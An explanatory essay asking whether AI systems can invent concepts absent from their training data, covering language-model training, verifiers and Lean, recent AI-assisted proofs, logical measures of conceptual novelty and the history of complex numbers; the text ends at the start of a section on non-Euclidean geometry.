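# Can AI systems invent concepts that their training data never contained?

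## What the question asks and what a learned system is

Inventing a new concept means introducing a new kind of thing for facts to be about, which is different from finding a new fact. Mathematics has clear examples of both. One new fact came in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the previous bounds were 246, which stood for more than a decade, and 240, which the mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reached. The proof, in OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, takes estimates from Stadlmann and from an earlier collaboration and combines them with further conditions on how certain products factorise. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that Romyar Sharifi obtained by prompting the same model, has since lowered the bound again.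 These results were hard to prove, but anyone who knows what a prime number is can understand them.

By contrast, no search of the ordinary number line can find the square root of minus one. Every number on that line gives zero or a positive result when multiplied by itself, so somebody had to propose a new kind of number.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish in general terms between searching within a space and changing the space. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) uses the phrase "ontological creativity" for the capacity to invent new ways of categorising and understanding a domain. An *ontological leap* introduces a new kind of object or basic concept, rather than a new fact about familiar ones.

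Popular arguments often fail to distinguish new knowledge from new concepts. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley (2025) asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, how many pieces of avocado toast would cost as much as renovating Union Station in Washington. The answer, roughly half a billion, is justified, apparently true, and very probably a belief nobody had held before. New knowledge in this sense is easy to produce, and two web searches would have been enough here. Masley suspects that people who deny that AI can create knowledge really mean that it can't create new concepts, and has some sympathy with that view.

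### How a language model learns

A *learned system* is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting parameters to data or feedback rather than from hand-written rules. In a language model the parameters are the *weights*, the strengths of the connections in a large network of simple processing nodes. Nobody specifies which features the network should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and that useful features form in the process. For example, in a network that processes images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces.

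Training a language model starts with prediction. Developers collect an immense amount of text, most of it human writing from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the passage is $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the weights are $\theta$, training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

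A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The model therefore does best when its probabilities match those of the *training distribution*, the probability distribution that its training examples come from. Most of the suspicion about concepts arises because the formula rewards good guesses about what somebody wrote, not better ideas that nobody had. Masley describes the result as a model that training has rewarded for keeping to our conceptual universe and punished for straying from it.

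After this stage, a model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers next use human feedback. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of backflips. People can easily say which of two backflips is better, but would struggle to write down a formula for a good one. So people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This improves the politeness and helpfulness of answers more reliably than their accuracy. Aalto University's *Summary* of its course on language models notes that preferred answers "are not necessarily correct answers".

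The third stage doesn't rely on human taste. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model trains on its own attempts, which are rewarded when they pass a *verifier*, an automatic check such as a test suite or a proof checker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the code and checks that the tenth number is 55. The training loop samples many answers to many questions, adjusts the weights to make the answers that passed more likely, and repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same few problems.

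This stage can both help and hinder a model in forming new concepts. The verifier in the primes example checks only the last line, so the model can reach the answer by a route that no person ever wrote down. But the model must happen to produce a passing answer before it can be rewarded, and Lambert describes the effect as making robust the behaviours that already worked occasionally before this training began.

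### Search, self-play and Lean

A verifier is also useful after training, without any change to the model's weights. A program can ask a model for a thousand candidate solutions, check each one, and return the most promising to the model to improve. How much credit the model deserves for the results is open to dispute. Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, compares such systems to a random number generator attached to a program that tests for primes. It would find primes nobody had seen, but nobody would call it clever. The comparison is weaker when random guesses rarely pass the check. About one in 2,300 numbers with a thousand digits is prime, so random guessing soon finds one. A random string of symbols is almost never a proof of anything interesting, so finding such a proof depends mostly on the quality of the model's proposals.

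Cao and Yang see a different limit. A verifier gives quick, decisive answers because someone has already settled what a candidate looks like and what counts as success. The concepts "entropy" and "gene" proved their value later, in theories and experiments that people could not have framed without them, rather than by scoring well on an existing test.

Training data does not always come from people. In *self-play*, a system makes its own. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games. It played against itself, and the training algorithm adjusted its weights to favour the moves that its search favoured and to predict the winner more accurately. The rules served as the verifier. Language models now also learn partly from machine-made text. For example, Anthropic trained its model Claude Fable 5 on a mixture that included synthetic data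 from other models.

The strictest verifier in common use for mathematics is *Lean*, a formal language and program that checks every step of a proof. The idea is about a century old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) cites David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements $A_1, \dots, A_n$ in which each $A_i$ either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$. Checking such a list takes no insight. Lean's logic has a different form, but checking a Lean proof also takes no insight, and a small core program accepts or rejects each step.

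People have to give Lean an exact statement. Morrison's *Bounded gaps between primes* poses the older prime-gap theorem as a task for Lean in this form: for every $n$ there exist primes $p < q$ with $n \le p$ and $q - p \le 246$. Morrison adds that Lean's shared library already defines prime numbers but lacks the sieve methods used in the known proofs, so anyone who takes up the task has to build those first.

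Models now write Lean themselves. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Astra translated all ten of its new results into Lean in August 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the primes. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. No one is going to read all that, or needs to, because Lean checks it. But Lean accepts any well-formed definition and checks only what follows from it, not whether the concept it defines is fertile or pointless.

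### Weights and context

What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, which ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. The rest of its information is in its *context*: the user's request, any accompanying documents, the results of tools, and the model's own reasoning so far. The context has a limited size. According to OpenAI, the usual remedy is to summarise the session when the context fills up, but each summary can drop details, such as why a particular fix failed. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search the older material. When Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a lasting file of notes for the card game Slay the Spire, its play improved three times as much as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8's did with the same help.

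None of this changes the weights. If a model comes up with a useful new concept halfway through a long task, the next conversation starts without it unless someone saves the notes or trains the model on them. *Continual learning*, a lasting change to what a system knows as it works, would require more than notes.

### What the training data may have lacked

Saying that the training data never contained a concept can mean at least four things, which negative numbers can illustrate.

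The training data may lack only the word for a concept. This is the easiest kind of absence to check but the least informative, because a merchant's ledger can record debts for a century without the phrase "negative number". A new concept also doesn't need a new word; as Cao and Yang note, it may be a new and stable meaning for an old one. The data may instead lack a definition. The merchant adds up debts and sets them against assets correctly, but nobody has ever written down the rules. A learner who states those rules has done something real, but with a lot of help from the merchant's examples.

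Training data that lacks a concept may also lack the ingredients for it. For inventing negative numbers, text in which 5 − 3 has an answer and 3 − 5 has none gives a learner much more to work with than text without subtraction. Cao and Yang imagine a model trained without any mathematics that sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They hold that no current system would form the concept of number from these and keep it for later use.

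On the strictest reading, the data contained no use of the idea. Masley has this reading in mind, and finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if its training text contained nothing implying that they exist. That condition also excludes the merchant's ledger, thermometers and basement floors.

A proof from spring 2026 shows how different the answers can be under these readings. It concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. The total for a set is the sum of $1/(n \log n)$ over its members $n$. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that this total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows. The best proven bound for sets whose members are all large was about 1.399. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem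 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof.

The method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large number and divides repeatedly, for example from 12 to 4 to 2 to 1. Each number in this chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. If the divisions are chosen at random so that the chain passes through each $n$ with probability about $1/(n \log n)$, the scores of the numbers in a primitive set are roughly the probabilities of mutually exclusive events and therefore cannot add up to much more than 1.

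The proof constructs a random rule that does this from the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda(q)$, which equals $\log p$ when $q$ is a power of a prime $p$ and zero otherwise. For any $n$ above 1, the values of $\Lambda$ over all divisors of $n$ add up to $\log n$, so $\Lambda(q)/\log n$ can serve as the probability of dividing by $q$. From 12, the descent divides by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28, and by 3 with probability 0.44.

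The training data contained the formula but not this use of it. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the formula was well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics, but that nobody had thought to apply it to this type of question. Tao (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, observes that many earlier arguments had in effect relied on another descent, one that always divides by the largest prime factor, without describing it as such. Tao also says that the AI-assisted proofs uncovered the key change of descent, though not quite in the paper's notation and framework, so some of the conceptual tidying was human work. All the objects involved are whole numbers, so the result is an impressive new use of old tools rather than a case of introducing a new kind of object.

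Outsiders can seldom check any of these absences for a current model, because developers disclose little about their training data. A test question may have been in that data, a problem researchers call data contamination. The phrase "training data" is also ambiguous, because it could include the model's own outputs. If a model first reaches an idea in its own rewarded attempts, later versions of the model have been trained on that idea, even though no human text contained it.

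### Why forecasters care, and the main answers

The answer affects forecasts of the pace of AI. If progress in AI research sometimes requires an ontological leap, and AI systems cannot make one, automated research would quickly exhaust what existing concepts allow and then stall until a person supplied the next one. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) calls the matter open for science as a whole, and says that an AI useful mainly for incremental progress would be "an accelerator of normal science", meaning work inside an accepted framework. Masley suspects that the same inability could keep language models from ever fully matching human intelligence.

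One answer is no, because a model that learned to match human text is confined to human concepts. Goedecke replies that people also get their ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced, so any such limit would apply to them too. Cao and Yang attribute the problem to current systems lacking a way to introduce new concepts, keep them and judge which are worth keeping, though they grant that some program-writing systems already do this within narrow bounds. On a more generous view, AI systems have already invented such concepts, and *Agentic Digital Twins* cites software that sorted unlabeled astronomical data and identified classes of object that fit neither "star" nor "galaxy".

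Others have tested the question with experiments. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) treats the leap as *abduction*, which means proposing a new hypothesis to explain a surprising fact, and tests it with small finite puzzles. Each puzzle's constraints rule out the answer a model would most naturally give, and a correct solution has to add elements and relations that the data do not show. Several models found correct solutions.

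## Kinds of conceptual novelty

Adding an element to a finite puzzle is a much smaller step than introducing infinite sets. Logicians can say how much smaller by comparing what a theory can express and prove before and after a new concept is added. The smallest steps are definitions that can be replaced with existing terms. Larger steps add new objects that the old theory can model, and the largest add axioms that go beyond anything it can model.

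### Explicit definitions

An explicit definition introduces a term by equating it with an expression in the old language. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) defines $Gx$ to mean that $x > 3$ and $x < 10$. On the traditional account, a definition must meet two conditions. *Eliminability* requires that every sentence containing $G$ be provably equivalent to some sentence without it. *Conservativeness* requires that any sentence without $G$ that is provable using the definition also be provable without it. More generally, a *conservative extension* is a richer theory that proves nothing new about the objects of the old one.

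Some statements that look like definitions don't qualify. Suppose $Gx$ means that $x > y$ and $x < 10$. Then 5 is $G$ if $y$ is 1 but not if $y$ is 7, so the "definition" produces a contradiction.

Removing a term can also take some work. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers from zero upwards, has symbols for addition and multiplication but none for powers. The equations $m^0 = 1$ and $m^{n+1} = m^n \cdot m$ define powers. Replacing the left-hand side of the second equation with the right still leaves a power, but a theorem of Peano arithmetic guarantees an equivalent definition that doesn't use powers.

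Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell called definitions "typographical conveniences", but they also wrote that the definition of a common idea may "express a notable advance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*). The length of proofs helps explain how both claims could be right.

### How a removable concept can decide whether anyone finds a proof

A lemma is an intermediate result that a proof establishes once and then uses. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that lemmas are unnecessary in some logical systems. Carbone and Semmes (1997) put it this way in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*: "You can make proofs without lemmas."

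Proofs can become enormously longer without lemmas, as Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in 1979. *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) constructs a series of formulas $C_k$ whose proofs with lemmas grow only in proportion to $k$. Without lemmas, their length grows faster than every fixed tower of exponentials, such as $2^{2^{2^k}}$. For $k = 6$, a proof with lemmas needs at most 253 lines, while resolution, a standard method in automated provers, needs at least $10^{19200}$ clauses.

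*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) explains a construction that shows where the saving comes from. Suppose the only premises about a property $I$ are that 0 has it and that $x + 1$ has it whenever $x$ does. We want to prove that 65,536 has it without using mathematical induction on $I$. A proof without lemmas must proceed one number at a time. If it left out the step from 40,000 to 40,001, a property that holds only up to 40,000 would satisfy every premise the proof used but fail for 65,536.

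A defined property gets there much faster. Let

$$J(x) \text{ mean: for every } y, \text{ if } I(y) \text{ then } I(y + 2^x).$$

Zero has $J$, because adding $2^0$ is adding 1. If $x$ has $J$ then so does $x + 1$, because adding $2^x$ twice is the same as adding $2^{x+1}$. A proof can therefore show in sixteen steps that 16 has $J$, and so that $0 + 2^{16}$, which is 65,536, has $I$. We can define $K$ from $J$ in the same way that we defined $J$ from $I$. Four steps with $K$ then replace the sixteen with $J$, and another definition of the same form reduces the four to two. Each new definition adds another exponential to the size of the numbers a short proof can reach. The proof is shorter because of lemmas about $J$, not because of the letter $J$, but nobody would think of those lemmas without the concept.

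Automated provers have run into the same difficulty. In 1987 the logician George Boolos devised an inference with five premises. Three define an extremely fast-growing function $f$, and the other two state that 1 has a property $d$ and that the successor of anything with $d$ also has it. The conclusion is that $f(5,5)$ has $d$. In first-order logic, which allows generalisations about things but not about their properties, the shortest derivation is astronomically long. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2022) explains that a derivation takes only a page or two in second-order logic, which also allows generalisations about properties.

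Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, found that provers for these richer logics could not solve the problem unaided. The researchers then supplied two definitions by hand. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and the successor of each of its members, and $p(x, y)$ means that $f(x, y)$ belongs to every inductive set. With these definitions, several provers found a short proof and worked out the necessary lemmas themselves. One prover, E, took less than fifteen seconds of processor time. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Boolos’ Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, later found that one definition was enough.

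The provers had failed because their designers, to keep the search manageable, had largely ruled out the necessary move. A prover that may introduce any formula as a lemma has infinitely many choices at every step. Benzmüller and colleagues point out, however, that avoiding such moves completely makes some solvable problems unsolvable in practice. This case differs slightly from Orevkov's, because definitions that generalise over sets also draw on the power of a stronger logic. Finding such definitions may not take genius, since Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that a prover could introduce inductive sets routinely whenever a problem defines a function step by step, as this one does.

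### New objects that the old theory can model

Negative numbers can be defined using only counting numbers, although they seem to be more than a definition because no counting number solves $x + 5 = 3$. A merchant can record credits of $a$ and debts of $b$ as a pair $(a, b)$, and treat $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ as the same balance when $a + d = b + c$. The claim that $x + 5 = 3$ has a solution then becomes the claim that some counting numbers $a$ and $b$ satisfy $a + 5 = b + 3$, which is true for $a = 0$ and $b = 2$.

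Such a translation is called an *interpretation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals*, one theory is interpretable in another, roughly speaking, when a translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second. Henri Poincaré interpreted hyperbolic geometry, which is non-Euclidean, in Euclidean geometry by modelling it inside an ordinary circle. An interpretation also shows that the new theory is consistent if the old one is, because any contradiction in the new theory would translate into a contradiction in the old one.

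Masley's example of a concept that a model could hardly invent is negative numbers, but by this measure they are a modest step, because anyone who can handle pairs of counting numbers has the material for them. However, people usually find the interpretation after they have the concept, and it can have properties that the concept lacks. For example, set theorists define the ordered pair $\langle x, y \rangle$ as the set $\{\{x\}, \{x, y\}\}$. This works because two such sets are equal exactly when their components match in order. It also makes $x$ a member of a member of the pair, which isn't part of the ordinary idea. The definition shows that sets can serve as ordered pairs, but whoever devised it had to know already how ordered pairs behave.

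New objects can shorten proofs, just as definitions can. One limited way of adding sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic is conservative, meaning that the extended theory proves nothing new about numbers. Yet some statements about numbers have vastly shorter proofs in the extended theory.

### Axioms that raise consistency strength

Other additions have no model in the old theory. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency. Full second-order arithmetic, which asserts the existence of more sets of numbers, proves that statement but cannot prove its own consistency. A theory that adds sets of sets of numbers can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues with each higher level of sets. *Consistency strength* ranks theories by which others they can prove consistent.

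The axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite set exists, raises consistency strength. Set theory without it is no stronger than arithmetic, because each finite set can be coded as a number. Adding the axiom lets set theory prove that the weaker theory is consistent. The weaker theory cannot model the stronger one. If it could, any contradiction in the stronger theory would translate into one in the weaker. The stronger theory could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

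New axioms do not always have this effect. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute it. They can still interpret both the theory that adds it and the theory that adds its denial.

Greater logical strength also doesn't always mean a newer idea. Adding the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent makes Peano arithmetic stronger, but the statement is about ordinary numbers and introduces no new kind of object. Hyperbolic geometry is no stronger than Euclidean geometry, which can model it, yet it changed far more of what mathematicians thought possible. The logical scale measures how far a new theory goes beyond an old one in principle, not how hard the new theory was to think of.

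### Boden's three types and Kuhn's paradigms

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes three types of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity*. *Combinational* creativity is putting familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity is working within a style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, to find out what its rules allow. *Transformational* creativity is changing or dropping one of those rules, so that people can have ideas that the old style excluded.

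Boden's example of transformation is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were basically strings of carbon atoms, but Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. His proposal opened up the field of aromatic chemistry, even though it is hardly a step on the logical scale, since a ring can be described in terms of atoms and bonds as easily as a string can. Whether an idea is transformational therefore depends on which rules people had been following, often without stating them.

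The boundary is also blurred. Even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before, so Boden accepts that someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest type for computers. A program could produce new combinations "until kingdom come", but choosing the interesting ones required knowledge that no program had. Language models have been trained on far more text than any person could read, so lack of knowledge is now much less of an obstacle, though knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement.

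In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described a larger change, in which a scientific community replaces its paradigm, the accepted framework of normal science. This may happen when enough results fail to fit the paradigm, and it changes the meaning of old words. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, and afterwards they counted the Earth but not the Sun. The logical scale doesn't describe this kind of change well, because an extension keeps all the old theorems, while a paradigm change discards some of them.

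In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes about how minds acquire new ideas, draws a similar contrast for a single mind. Some novelty fits in beside what the mind already has, and some consists of many coordinated changes to what it has. The essay compares this to the difference between adding a function to a program and rewriting the whole program in a different style. The rewritten program may do the same job, so someone who looked only at its output would miss the change.

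### New to whom, and from where

Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. In Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell*, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare wrote it first. It would be less so if an adult had just encouraged her to find metaphors and mentioned one or more of the ingredients. Similarly, a language model's idea is less imaginative if the prompt contained part of it.

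In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says that a person has an idea *originarily* if it arose in that person's own thinking, and non-originarily if, for example, the person copied it. Every historically new idea is originary for somebody, but an originary idea may be a reinvention. Benson-Tilsen thinks that children largely form the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word to it, and that language models do not learn this way. If that is right, a model's fluent use of thousands of concepts would not show that it can form one itself.

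This differs from Masley's distinction between new knowledge and new concepts, which is about what the idea is, not how someone got it. The avocado toast calculation was probably both originary and new to history, but it used only familiar concepts. A child who works out negative numbers alone has an originary concept that is new to the child, though other people already know it.

### Three hard cases

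A renamed old idea adds only a new word. In logical terms, it is a definition with a single old term on the right-hand side. Renamings can be hard to spot because the old term may belong to another field or school. For example, Buss calls the properties $J$ and $K$ "inductive initial segments" and notes that other logicians call them "inductive cuts". Someone who searched the literature for only one of these names could easily mistake the idea for a new one.

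The same technique is also an example of independent rediscovery. Buss traces it essentially to Gentzen, credits Robert Solovay with making it well known, and reports that others rediscovered it on at least two occasions. The rediscoverers had an originary idea that was new to them but not to history. Such a rediscovery is as much evidence that a system can invent concepts as the original discovery would be, provided the system had no access to the earlier work. That lack of access is less plausible for a model trained on most of the internet than for a logician in 1970.

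A definition can also be new but useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. The definition is conservative, eliminable, and quite possibly new when it was written, but no one has needed it since. A program could produce a million like it overnight. Boden excludes such cases by requiring creative ideas to be valuable. One way to measure a definition's value is by how much longer proofs become without it and the lemmas that depend on it. Removing "raimex" lengthens no proofs, whereas removing inductive sets makes the proof of Boolos's conclusion grow from a page or two to a length no computer could store. This measure can undervalue a young concept whose best theorems nobody has stated yet.

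### What each kind of evidence can test

Experiments that withhold a concept from a model are best suited to testing for originary ideas, because the experimenters know which concept they removed and can recognise it if it reappears. Transformational creativity is harder to test. The OMEGA benchmark builds mathematics problems around Boden's types of creativity, but Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, consider the general problem open and perhaps unsolvable. The test's designer must describe the enlarged space of ideas in advance, which is itself an act of transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi expect the purest form to appear unplanned instead, for example if an agent derived a new non-Euclidean geometry.

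Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by using a *historical-cutoff model*, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. They can test whether the model can produce a discovery that people made after that date, so they don't have to invent the answer themselves. If the discovery is general relativity, they can also check whether the model's output drops old assumptions, as Kuhn's revolutions require.

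Program-writing systems that use *library learning* name recurring pieces of code and reuse them as new basic operations. Each operation is explicitly defined, and researchers can measure its value by how much it shortens later programs. Algorithms discovered by AI can be historically new results, but a high score from a verifier is weaker evidence of a new concept.

Readers can examine the AI proofs of 2026 more closely by listing the definitions in a proof, checking whether earlier mathematicians had them, and estimating how much harder the proof would be without them. But a proof in Lean that adds no axioms of its own cannot go beyond the consistency strength of Lean's logic, however original its definitions are. A proof or benchmark score cannot establish a paradigm change by itself, because that depends on whether other researchers reorganise their work around the new idea, which may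 take decades.

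## Complex numbers, non-Euclidean geometry and set theory

Complex numbers, non-Euclidean geometry and set theory are three of the largest ontological leaps in mathematics, and historians can follow each one step by step through surviving letters, textbooks and papers. On the scale from replaceable definitions through interpretations to stronger axioms, complex numbers and non-Euclidean geometry are interpretations, while set theory goes beyond anything the older mathematics could model. Nobody knew this when the work began. In each case, people came across the new objects while trying to solve a problem in existing mathematics.

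### Complex numbers

Most European mathematicians of the sixteenth century thought of a number as a measure of something, such as a length, an area or a sum of money. Even negative numbers seemed doubtful to them. René Descartes still called the negative solutions of equations false in the seventeenth century (Krasnok, 2026, *From False Roots to Phasors*).

Square roots of negative numbers were stranger but easy to dismiss. In the *Ars Magna* of 1545, Gerolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 40. The usual method gives $5 + \sqrt{-15}$ and $5 - \sqrt{-15}$. *A brief tour through the history of complex numbers* (2019) quotes Cardano putting aside "the mental tortures involved" and multiplying the two to get $25 - (-15) = 40$. According to *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano* (2008), Cardano thought such a result as subtle as it was useless. That opinion was reasonable,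 because two real numbers that add up to 10 have a product of at most 25, so the problem has no real solution.

Cubic equations were harder to dismiss. Take

$$x^3 = 15x + 4,$$

which has the solution 4, because 64 is 60 + 4. Cardano's method writes $x$ as a sum $u + v$. Cubing the sum gives $x^3 = 3uv\,x + u^3 + v^3$, which matches the equation if $uv = 5$ and $u^3 + v^3 = 4$. So $u^3$ and $v^3$ are two numbers that add up to 4 and multiply to 125. This is the old impossible problem again, and its solutions are $2 \pm \sqrt{4 - 125}$. The formula therefore gives

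$$x = \sqrt[3]{2 + \sqrt{-121}} + \sqrt[3]{2 - \sqrt{-121}}.$$

This time the equation has three real solutions: 4, $-2 + \sqrt{3}$ and $-2 - \sqrt{3}$. Cardano knew that 4 was a solution but could not explain why the method for finding it involved square roots of −121.

Rafael Bombelli, an engineer from Bologna, carried the calculation through in *L'Algebra* (1572). Treat $\sqrt{-1}$ as a quantity whose square is −1, and otherwise apply the usual rules. Then

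$$(2 + \sqrt{-1})^3 = 8 + 12\sqrt{-1} - 6 - \sqrt{-1} = 2 + 11\sqrt{-1},$$

and $11\sqrt{-1}$ is $\sqrt{-121}$. The first cube root in the formula is therefore $2 + \sqrt{-1}$, the second is $2 - \sqrt{-1}$, and their sum is 4.

Finding these cube roots is easy for someone who already knows that the solution is 4. If they are $a + b\sqrt{-1}$ and $a - b\sqrt{-1}$, their sum $2a$ must be 4 and their product $a^2 + b^2$ must be 5, so $a$ is 2 and $b$ can be 1. Someone who doesn't know the solution has to solve $4a^3 - 15a = 2$ instead, and writing $x$ for $2a$ turns that back into $x^3 = 15x + 4$. Bombelli had therefore shown that a formula which seemed to have broken down was correct, but he had not found a new way to solve the equation. Mathematicians later proved that formulas for solving cubics can't always avoid square roots of negative numbers. If a cubic with whole-number coefficients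 has three real solutions and none of them is a whole number or a fraction, no expression built from arithmetic and real-valued roots can give them.

Curtin, Sandifer and Stoudt (1996), in *Rafael Bombelli's L'Algebra*, went through the book page by page and found a less dramatic story than in the usual histories. Bombelli introduces the new quantities before any cubic comes up, and on reaching $x^3 = 15x + 4$ on page 293 simply states that $x = 4$. He put his effort into the rules for calculating with these quantities. He held that the new quantity was neither positive nor negative, and called it *più di meno* when adding it and *meno di meno* when subtracting it. He gave the rules for multiplication in eight lines of verse, one of which amounts to $\sqrt{-1} \times \sqrt{-1} = -1$. Curtin and colleagues also note that when Bombelli added a number and a root, he wrote the larger one first,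 but with $\sqrt{-1}$ there is no telling which is larger. He avoided this difficulty by not treating the new quantity as a root. Fiocca, in *From del Ferro to Bombelli*, adds that Bombelli was the first to state in general that all three solutions are real for cubics like $x^3 = 15x + 4$, and that he verified this in many examples.

The rules worked, but for more than two centuries nobody could say what they described. Descartes introduced the word "imaginary", and according to *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019) he meant it with contempt. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who studied Bombelli's book, was more careful. As *Infinitesimals, Imaginaries, Ideals, and Fictions* (2013) reconstructs his view, imaginary quantities cannot answer "how many?", but their rules are analogous to the rules for real quantities, and their results can be checked independently, as anyone can check that 4 solves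 the equation. Carl Friedrich Gauss was still cautious at the end of the eighteenth century. His thesis was about the theorem that every polynomial equation has a complex solution, yet it avoided imaginary numbers, even though he already had a concrete picture of them.

Caspar Wessel, Jean-Robert Argand and Gauss each represented complex numbers as points in a plane, with $a + b\sqrt{-1}$ placed $a$ units across and $b$ units up. Multiplying by −1 turns a point half a circle about the origin. Multiplying by $\sqrt{-1}$ twice is the same as multiplying by −1, so doing it once should turn the point a quarter circle. A quarter turn is impossible on a line, where a point can only stay on its side of the origin or flip to the other, so no number on the line can be $\sqrt{-1}$. In general, multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their distances from the origin and adds their angles. Bombelli's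 cube follows this rule, since $2 + \sqrt{-1}$ lies at an angle of about 26.6 degrees and its cube, $2 + 11\sqrt{-1}$, lies at three times that, about 79.7 degrees.

William Rowan Hamilton wanted an account that did not lean on a picture. Hamilton, in *Theory of Conjugate Functions, or Algebraic Couples*, complained in 1837 that algebra asked people to accept magnitudes that were neither greater than nothing, nor less than nothing, nor equal to nothing, and remarked that it must be hard to found a science on such grounds. The remedy had already appeared in 1834, when Hamilton, in *On Conjugate Functions, or Algebraic Couples*, defined two operations on pairs of real numbers:

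$$(x, y) + (a, b) = (x + a,\; y + b), \qquad (x, y) \times (a, b) = (xa - yb,\; xb + ya).$$

The second rule gives $(0, 1) \times (0, 1) = (-1, 0)$. If $(a, 0)$ stands for the ordinary number $a$, then $(0, 1)$ is a square root of minus one, defined using only real numbers. Every statement about complex numbers becomes a statement about pairs of real numbers, so this is an interpretation on the logical scale, and the theory of complex numbers is consistent if the theory of real numbers is.

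But the pairs came more than 260 years after Bombelli, and probably no one could have started with them. The more obvious rule for multiplying pairs is $(x, y) \times (a, b) = (xa, yb)$, which gives a consistent system in which minus one, the pair $(-1, -1)$, has no square root. Only someone who already knew how imaginary numbers behave would have a reason to prefer the other rule. Hamilton came to the pairs this way, while trying to interpret John Graves's results about imaginary logarithms.

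### Non-Euclidean geometry

In 1829, Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry in which Euclid's claims about parallel lines were false. Eight years later, Hamilton wrote an essay contrasting the unclear state of algebra with the sound state of geometry, in which he said that "no candid and intelligent person can doubt" what Euclid taught about parallel lines.

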